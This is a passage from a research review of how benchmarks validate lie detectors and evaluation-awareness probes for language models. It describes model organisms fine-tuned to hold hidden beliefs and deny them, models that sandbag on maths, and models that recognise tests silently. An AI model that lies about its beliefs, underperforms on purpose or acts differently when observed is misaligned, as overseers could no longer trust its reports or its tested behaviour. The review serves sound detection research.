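The model may also be playing a role. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were safe, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would write prompts like MASK's, it very often named an AI safety researcher.

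Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which looks like a lie because it normally gives its real name. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same lasting effect on Gemini, so it wasn't simply following instructions. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would mean it wasn't lying.

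### Five workarounds

Researchers could ignore intent and look only for statements that the model believes are false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes, which has the same problems. A wrong answer can be automatic, a line of fiction isn't clearly a falsehood, and a prompt can still change what the model believes.

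Another source of labels is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a benchmark that relies on this would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write about it, so it couldn't distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that detects only the deception a model writes about. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

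Researchers who fine-tune a belief into a model still have to check that the model adopted it, even though they chose the belief, and the available checks are the same as for any other model. Checking is hardest if they also trained the model to hide the belief, because asking the model no longer works. It helps to choose a belief that affects other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

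The last two ideas are to study agents in realistic tasks, where their actions may contradict what they say, and to develop detectors on simple cases in the hope that they generalise. An agent's behaviour in realistic tasks usually has many possible explanations. Detectors may well generalise, but nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues consider these approaches valuable but insufficient on their own.

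### What earlier models believed

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute combined two of these workarounds by fine-tuning models with hidden beliefs and checking the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. They first surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms previously used to test lie detection or auditing, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

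For three of the families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these is AuditBench, which was built to test whether investigators can name a planted habit. Another is a set of models that deliberately underperform, whose developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Three more families had indirect evidence. In one, the models give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data. The hints fit only that word, which suggests that the model has learned the word, but it may have learned only which hints go with which prompts.

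The best evidence was for models trained to assume that the user is a man, or a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested them on new tasks where the user's gender matters but the question doesn't ask about it. A model trained to assume the user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. A later model, trained to assume a man, did so 49% of the time.

Confessions aren't reliable evidence of belief either, at least from Llama 3.3, the base model for many of these organisms. When Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary Llama 3.3 about four habits it hadn't been trained to have, it confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

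### Thirteen models that write down what they hide

Cooney and colleagues then made 13 models by pairing two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen with seven hidden behaviours: four adapted from AuditBench, two beliefs about the user's gender, and a habit of underperforming on maths questions asked in English. They left out one of the 14 possible combinations because the model didn't lie consistently enough.

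For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt that told the model to acknowledge the behaviour in its reasoning and deny it in its answer. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions, discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief, and had GPT-5.5 make small edits. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses without the system prompt.

In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a pleasant trip to the bakery. The model reasons that the user is a woman and chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asks directly about her gender, the model reasons that it knows she is a woman but should deny it, then answers that it has no information.

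The training data included this reasoning, so a model could have learned to write it without holding the belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the gender and maths models on new kinds of task. The gender models assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because it could often answer acceptably without using it. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, some disguised as interview puzzles. This is much stronger evidence than most earlier model organisms had, but it covers only six of the 13 models. For the seven based on AuditBench, the evidence is mainly the reasoning they learned to write.

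### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The *reasoning judge* is GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
- The *Apollo probe* reads the model's activations as it answers. Its training data are factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
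- The *Did-You-Lie probe* (DYL), which they developed, asks the model whether its last message was a lie and reads the activations at its yes or no.
- The *unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation, and uses the (log-)probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".

The test for prompted lies used trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or 64 that encourage honesty. It covered 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

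They then tested the detectors on the 13 fine-tuned models, using questions about the hidden behaviour and control questions that the model should answer honestly. The table shows medians. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
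|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies. On prompted lies by the two original Qwen models, it had scored 0.95 and 0.97.

Part of the collapse in balanced accuracy comes from the choice of cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set these three detectors to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If every lie scored just below the cut-off, a detector would get a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 even if it ranked all the lies above all the honest answers. The Apollo probe still had some ability to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. Cut-offs are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier study, the Apollo probe caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues corrected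 an apparent calibration error in that study's code, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions to an original Qwen model as a system prompt, to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of lie. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. DYL scored 0.85, so the researchers attribute its lower scores on the trained versions to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may make a lie harder to detect, or the fine-tuned model may not always hold the belief, in which case there is less lying to detect. The second problem is less likely with the system prompt, because the model has just read the user's gender.

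### Verification as lie detection

To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is a form of lie detection, so a benchmark can include only lies that some method can already detect in at least one setting. They acknowledge that verifying beliefs through written reasoning favours a detector that reads the same reasoning.

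This selection effect is different from label noise. Suppose fine-tuned models give 100 denials. In 70, the model believes otherwise, and the other 30 are reflexes. The written reasoning reveals 50 of the 70 lies. One benchmark labels all 100 denials as lies, while another includes only the 50 that the reasoning reveals. Suppose also that no detector flags any honest control answers.

| Detector | Denials it flags | Score if all 100 count as lies | Score on the 50 verified lies |
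|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lie detector | The 70 lies | 70% | 100% |
| Reasoning judge | The 50 lies its evidence reveals | 50% | 100% |
| Detector of trained denials | All 100 | 100% | 100% |

Thirty of the first benchmark's labels are wrong, so a detector that flags every trained denial scores higher than the perfect one. The second benchmark has no wrong labels, but it can't distinguish the perfect detector from a judge that misses 20 of the 70 lies.

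Studies of human suspects have a similar problem. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that researchers validating a polygraph method on real cases usually have no ground truth, and that confessions are a problematic substitute because they may depend on the test's outcome. For example, if police press hardest on suspects who fail the test, guilty suspects who pass are less likely to confess and more likely to be left out of the data.

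Cooney and colleagues' benchmark probably has both problems. They warn that some labels may still be wrong, so even a perfect detector might not reach 100%. The selection effect mostly concerns the judge, whose score of 0.82 is weak evidence that it can detect lies a model doesn't write about. On the prompted lies, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 for four older models that don't write out their reasoning before answering, including Llama 3.3.

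The probes' low scores are harder to explain by selection, because a belief stated plainly in a model's reasoning should, if anything, be easier to find in its activations. Label noise is a more plausible cause, since a model that only recites the reasoning it learned would have no contrary belief for a probe to find.

### How Liars' Bench labels a lie

*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, mostly infers what a model believes in one situation from what it says in another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's subsets. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe at an early and a later layer of Mistral Small 3.1. The probe was trained on different kinds of lie from those it was tested on.

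| Subset | What counts as a lie | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of its usual description of itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender, though it shows this knowledge in parallel tests | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harmful request, multiple choice | The model contradicts the answer it gives in neutral conditions | 0.64 | 0.31 |
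| Harmful request, open question | The model denies knowing an answer that it has shown it knows | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also found that probes transferred poorly. They trained probes on a fifth subset, in which the system prompt tells the model to deceive. In this subset, a reply counts as a lie if the model gets wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on new examples of this type of lie but 0.67 on other types.

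These results are difficult to interpret because the labels are valid only if a belief carries over from one situation to the next. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with Gemini and Qwen, which was inspired by the convincing game, the prompt seemed to change the belief. They also examined an early version of the multiple-choice subset, in which a user claims to need the right answer to make a bioweapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, so it was not really trying to deceive.

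The multiple-choice subset may also have errors in its answer key. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answers that the benchmark treats as correct in its Llama 3.3 data. The checking model disagreed with the key for 34% of responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A wrong key raises the chance that Llama 3.3 was guessing, though the lie label can still be right, since a model can sincerely believe a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects results.

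An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can score below 0.5 even when the model isn't hiding the truth from it. In a simple game, a model has to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies may have learned either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will get the true bit wrong.

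For a model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains other studies' low scores. The game's prompt also states the bit, so the second probe may only have detected that copy.

### How the FIBS study labels a lie

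For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, about half of which contain a falsehood that can be identified from the conversation itself or from common knowledge. They then tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and on one of their own, which promotes a fictional cloud provider. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals that only the other models had. The same denial is a lie if the model has the goal and honest if it doesn't.

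These labels also depend on written reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a monitor that reads the reasoning flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor didn't. The probes didn't see the reasoning. Their main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight models, ranging from 0.63 to 1.00. In a separate comparison using control questions, its median was 0.94, while DYL had scored 0.75. The two studies differ in their questions, models and training data, but the result suggests that probes can exceed DYL's score on lies of this kind.

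The score of 0.63 was for the model that underperforms in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the label is wrong, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. As evidence, they report that an activation oracle also scored lowest on this model out of the eight, with an AUROC of 0.80, and that the probe's score rose to 0.93 when they included an example of the model's own underperformance earlier in the conversation.

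Their explanation may be right, but it conflicts with the written evidence. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, the maths models carried the behaviour over to new tasks more reliably than the gender models did. Every lie in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sample also came with reasoning that the monitor flagged as a sign of lying. Either the model was reciting something it didn't believe, or the probe missed a real lie. The oracle can't settle this because it relies on the same model's activations. The added example can't settle it either. It raised the probe's score on all eight models, so it may make lies easier to detect without changing what the model believes. Doubting a label because a detector's result contradicts it is circular, since the label was meant to test the detector.

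### Flagging bad conduct and making claims about belief

Many uses of a lie detector don't require knowing what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope* for lie detectors from a *strong hope*. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and is useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. Behavioural labels are enough to evaluate such a detector, because its purpose is to help catch misbehaviour. A model can also have harmful goals without being aware of them, so auditors would have to look for harmful behaviour even if they had a perfect lie detector.

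*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, shows that a probe can score well without reading the beliefs of the agent it is judging. It tested a probe for falsification against judgements of how Gemini agents had behaved, but the probe read activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed records of what the agents had done. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases with a cut-off set for a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

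A benchmark can also record conduct and motive separately. *DecepEval* (2026) instructs its AI judge to assess whether a coding agent behaved deceptively, for example by claiming to have run a check that it never ran. In a separate field, the judge records whether the evidence supports strategic deception, with "insufficient evidence" as an option.

The strong hope is for claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Cooney and colleagues argue that such claims matter because the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals to pursue them consistently without getting caught. A single harmful act could be a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. Behavioural labels can't validate a detector for this purpose because they don't distinguish a lie from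 a reflex or a sincere error. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well beyond current methods.

In the FIBS results, the main probe caught a median of 40% of the lies when the cut-off was set for a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. If auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies it, a flag from the probe raises the probability to about 69%, which is a good reason to investigate. If the probe doesn't flag the denial, the probability only falls to about 6%. These estimates use a catch rate measured on lies that the models had revealed in their reasoning. Nobody knows the rate for lies that leave no such trace, and a claim about a model's beliefs would have to cover those too.

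## What the cases share, where they differ, and how labels can be kept independent

A benchmark can rank methods misleadingly even when its labels are correct, and doubtful labels can be enough to show that a method is bad. The table compares the nine cases by what the labels in each case have in common with the methods being scored.

| Case | Claim under test | Source of the label | What label and method can share | Which methods gain | Route to circularity |
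|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP and ACIC 2016 | A treatment's effect on individuals | Simulation formulas | An assumed shape for the effect | Indirect estimators, on IHDP | None, but the formulas tilt the ranking |
| Job-training data | A programme's average effect | A real lottery | The same treated men | Covariate adjustment, on the most popular sample | Filtered cases, though not deliberately |
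| InterpBench | Which components form a circuit | Training by interchange intervention | Swapping activations | Probably ACDC | Shared operation |
| MIB, circuits | Which connections a task needs | Output after replacing the rest | The type of replacement | Methods that use counterfactual values | Shared operation |
| MIB, variables | Where a model stores a variable | An assumed algorithm's prediction | The training objective | DAS | Shared operation |
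| SAEBench and SynthSAEBench | Whether latents match real features | Dataset categories, probes, outputs or simulated features | Linear features; on RAVEL, the search objective | SAEs that suit the simulation or proxy | Shared operation, on RAVEL |
| AuditBench and the Lottery study | Which habit a model hides | What the trainers meant to plant | Traces of the planting | Tools that pick up those traces | None, but the recipe tilts the ranking |
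| Pando and counterfactual tests | What a model will do next | The model's own responses | Sensitivity to input fields | Gradient methods | Shared operation, for field labels only |
| Lie detectors | Whether a model believes what it says | Written reasoning, or answers given elsewhere | The written reasoning | Judges that read it | Shared source and filtered cases |

Shared operation appears in most of the interpretability rows and in neither of the causal inference rows. Anyone with a network's weights can swap its activations repeatedly, whereas economists can't rerun the 1970s with a different lottery. Researchers therefore use the same swap to create labels, build methods and score those methods. Being able to intervene so easily removes Holland's problem for a single swap, but also makes this kind of circular validation easy to do by accident.

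In some rows, the problem is that results depend on how the benchmark was built, rather than that methods copy wrong labels. Changing one formula reversed most of the IHDP results. Matryoshka SAEs lost their lead on simpler synthetic data, and whether AuditBench's white-box tools helped depended on the training recipe.

The two fields also differ in what more data could achieve. With enough new lotteries, researchers could determine what the job-training programme did on average. It isn't clear what would settle a claim about mechanism, since even an exhaustive search of the tiny XOR network left many circuits that fitted it.

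### Three questions for any benchmark

A label should match the kind of claim it is used to check, whether that claim is about behaviour or mechanism. Pando's accuracy score is easy to justify because the claim and the label both concern the model's decisions. Planting something in a model doesn't by itself make the label mechanistic. AuditBench's trainers know which habit they tried to plant, but not what the network does internally to produce it.

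A benchmark's labels must be able to count against the method being tested. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, so a benchmark needs cases that could falsify them. In their toy example, every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that detects doctors and one that detects men would respond identically to this data, so only a new kind of sentence could distinguish them. MIB meets this requirement for DAS, because it tested whether DAS could find a carry variable in Gemma 2, and DAS failed. The requirement isn't met when a judge of written reasoning is tested on lies that were selected because the reasoning revealed them.

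A benchmark's ranking of methods may change if the labels are made in another way. In MIB, the counterfactual version of EAP lost its advantage on the planted circuit. Most benchmarks don't have a second set of labels to test this, since making one may take as much work as making the first. But a partial check can take little work, as it did for IHDP.

### A probe for "knows it is being tested"

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they do. Developers usually measure this *evaluation awareness* by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. That count can be misleading because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude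 Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for version 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

A probe might detect test awareness that a model doesn't mention. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe on labels taken from what models write. They gave three models harmful requests that mentioned either a plausible website or an obviously fake one. A language model then marked passages in the reasoning such as "the user might be testing my compliance". The probe averaged the activations over each marked passage and separated aware passages from unaware ones with 92.7% to 95.4% accuracy.

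These labels are fine for showing that the probe detects when a model is writing about being tested, but they are only a proxy for awareness. A model that recognises a test without mentioning it is labelled "unaware", so a probe that misses silent awareness isn't penalised. The probe also reads activations from the same words that determined the label. In one model, accuracy fell from about 95% to 71% when the probe instead read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe lost about half of its advantage over chance.

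Researchers can also label prompts by origin, counting benchmark questions as tests and user chats as ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on such labels and then rewrote user chats as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting the chats in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

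Devbunova then trained a second probe on both formats in both groups, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chats, a big improvement. But all the ordinary prompts still came from one collection of chats, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that collection's subject matter. It also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, even though it was meant to detect tests.

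Donnelly and colleagues planted a third kind of label in a model. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a model family that writes the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They then trained it further to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. Finally, they built ten probes on the original Qwen, which had not been trained on the symbol, and used them to predict when the trained model would write it.

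The best probe, trained on passages where the original model mentioned being tested, had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. Four probes built from contrasting statements, such as "you are talking to a real user" and "you are talking to an AI evaluator", had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but every prompt in that benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

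The drop from Abdelnabi and Salem's results isn't all due to the label. The two studies used different models and measures, and the later study's best probe read activations before the reasoning began. That probe may also have lost accuracy when moved from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Still, success on what models write doesn't guarantee success on the planted symbol.

The symbol is also an output, so it needs the same scrutiny. When told in a system prompt that it was being evaluated, the model wrote the symbol on 94.3% of the prompts in one safety benchmark but on only 0.4% of a set of simulated office scenarios. The model had presumably read the statement in both cases, so a missing symbol doesn't establish that the model is unaware of being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues' training data also paired the symbol with benchmark prompts and its absence with user chats, which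 reintroduces some of the layout problem. Layout isn't the whole explanation, because on a general knowledge benchmark the model wrote the symbol 99.7% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time when told that it wasn't being evaluated.

### Labels inherited from how an item was made

Labelling a prompt as a test because it came from a benchmark is an example of a wider problem, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes for language models used as judges. An item's label often comes from how the item was produced. If the production method also affects length or format, a judge can get the label right without detecting the quality it is supposed to assess.

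Chen and colleagues built a predictor that reads only surface features and tested it on five public sets of labels. It reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in a popular benchmark of chatbot answers. Some of that may be legitimate, since people can have good reasons to prefer a longer or better-organised answer. Their other example, RewardBench, is harder to excuse. Its designers tried to remove length as a clue by making sure the better answer was never longer. As a result, choosing the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs.

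Interpretability researchers have had the same problem with probes for types of reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that if all the examples of deduction come from one dataset and all the examples of induction from another, a probe can separate them perfectly by task format alone.

### Planting truth in real data

One remedy is to keep real data and change only the part for which the benchmark needs known answers. Statisticians call this the *plasmode* approach. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test methods for finding intersectional bias, which the paper defines as a model treating a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. For example, suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these effects simply add,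 the model places a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference in straight-line distance, further than either identity alone. Many audits would wrongly flag this as intersectional bias.

Nobody knows which combinations truly interact in a real model's answers. Rahul and colleagues therefore took three models' answers to personality and mental health questions about 10,000 invented people and rebuilt each answer as

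synthetic answer = overall average + shifts for the person's six attributes ± leftover.

The leftover is the part the averages don't explain, and its sign is random. Randomizing the sign keeps the effect of each attribute and most of the messiness of real answers, but cancels any interaction. The researchers could then plant interactions by shifting the answers of everyone in a chosen subgroup by a known amount.

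The researchers' own method fits a regression without interactions and looks for subgroups that depart from it. In datasets with nothing planted, it raised 0.09 false alarms per dataset, compared with 66.1 for the usual criterion. When interactions were planted, it found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32% even after the researchers had repaired its significance test.

The first generator never fits the regression that their method uses, so they call it an impartial check. Two additional generators do start from that regression. But the first is less independent than it sounds, because they assigned most of the attributes independently of one another, which makes group averages and regression coefficients nearly the same. Their method's significance test also flips the signs of residuals at random, just as the generator does. These similarities are unlikely to explain a gap of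 0.09 to 66.1, but they could matter in a closer comparison.

The result also depends on what the researchers plant. When they put the whole interaction into a single question, their method found 53% of the cases. A rival method that tests each question separately found 97%, though only about half of its flags were correct.

Realistic data can also make the planted truth wrong. Real answers are whole numbers, and rounding creates interactions that nobody planted. If the average answer is 2.0 and each of two attributes adds 0.3, either attribute alone gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. In rounded data with nothing planted, Rahul and colleagues' method flagged something in 20% of datasets, above its 5% target, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

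Interpretability researchers could try something similar by adding known features to a real model's activations. SynthSAEBench has to assume how the rest of the activations are distributed, and this approach would avoid that. Researchers would still have to decide what a feature looks like.

### Fresh data, controls and other interventions

Neuroscientists argued publicly about circularity in 2009. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In a simulated example on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the true difference between two conditions was zero, but the measured difference looked significant (p < 0.01) when the same data had determined which brain region to examine. Choosing the region with independent data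 removed the distortion.

Fresh data solve the problem when the error comes from noise, because noise differs between samples. They don't help when a label and a method share an assumption or a training objective, as with DAS in MIB.

A *negative control* is a case in which a sound method should find nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating every analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and accepting a finding only if it clearly exceeds the random network's result. For probes, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper calls this "a very low bar", because a method can beat a random network and still settle on one of many incompatible explanations.

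*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimates that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade. It recommends a more demanding control, a model that already contains the established facts, so that a proposed discovery has to explain something those facts don't. For a test-awareness probe, the equivalent control would be a classifier given only the prompt's layout.

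A control can rule out only the explanation it tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random ones and with simple rules based on prompt length and special tokens. Those are sensible checks, but Devbunova matched the lengths of test and chat prompts and still found that layout drove the results.

Planting the same thing in several independent ways helps with errors that nobody anticipated. The Lottery study found that the ranking of its recipes changed with the habit and the tool, which a single recipe could not have revealed. Making several models is expensive, and Donnelly and colleagues give this as a reason for making only one. The recipes may also share a flaw. Most of the Lottery recipes add a fine-tuning stage to a finished model, so a tool that exploits traces of fine-tuning could do well on all of those.

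Researchers can also score a method with an intervention it didn't use. Rahul and colleagues looked for patterns across thousands of different people, then checked their main findings by describing the same person again with only the identity labels changed. The check confirmed an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 open models. It also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them, which the original method had too little data to test. But the direction of the interactions changed with the wording of the prompt, so agreement that an interaction exists doesn't establish its direction.

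Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to the people and models involved. Human annotators decided whether an edit to a text should change the verdict, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three separate families. Using separate families reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies still made the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict.

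### Stating the assumptions

Few interpretability papers seem to state what their causal claims depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten prominent papers. *Identification assumptions* are the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. For activation patching, one such condition is that swapping activations doesn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused. This condition fails in the subspace illusion.

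None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did the same with caveats. The other two, both about how such scores fail, distinguished the score from the claim.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger sample had a dedicated section, but this is weak evidence about what the papers contain because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders often disagreed, and the number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

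A separate review, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion by comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. It distinguishes evidence that two things go together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. A probe, for instance, supplies only the first kind. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

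The qualification "could be read" matters because the review assigned a strength to common verbs and counted "encodes" as a strong causal word, even though some researchers use it to mean only that a probe works. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. But a benchmark needs a definite claim to test, so vague wording does some harm even when nobody means to exaggerate.

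Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test them or say what would count against them, and explain what changes if they fail. They acknowledge that this could turn into boilerplate. Economists have long had a similar custom, which clarified the dispute over the job-training data but didn't end it. Authors also can't disclose assumptions that nobody has noticed, such as the variance pattern that revealed the answers in causal discovery.

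### The objection that no label is independent

One could object that this advice is impossible to follow. Donnelly and colleagues point out that every existing label for test awareness comes from something observable: an answer to a question, the text of the reasoning, or the source and framing of the prompt. Their own symbol is also an observable output. Planted circuits depend on the training that installed them, and human labels depend on human judgement.

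A label's errors need to differ from those of the method under test, but the label doesn't need to be independent of everything else. Several imperfect labels can meet this requirement together even when none of them could alone. In the earlier example, where 20% of the labels were wrong, a mediocre method scored 95% by copying every error. On a second set of labels, equally noisy but with unrelated errors, the same method would score 65%. A perfect method would score 80% on both. Neither set is trustworthy alone, but the drop from 95% to 65% shows that the method copied the first set's errors.

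This works only if the labels fail in different ways. A test-awareness probe that agreed with both the origin of the prompts and the planted symbol might still be detecting multiple-choice layout, which influences both. A better label to add would come from keeping the prompts identical except for a sentence telling the model whether it is being evaluated. Layout wouldn't vary, so it couldn't explain the probe's success. This label has its own weaknesses, since the model may not believe the sentence and the probe may detect only the sentence itself. But a layout detector would fail on this label, and a detector of the added sentence would fail on the other two, so success on all three would be much harder to explain without test awareness.
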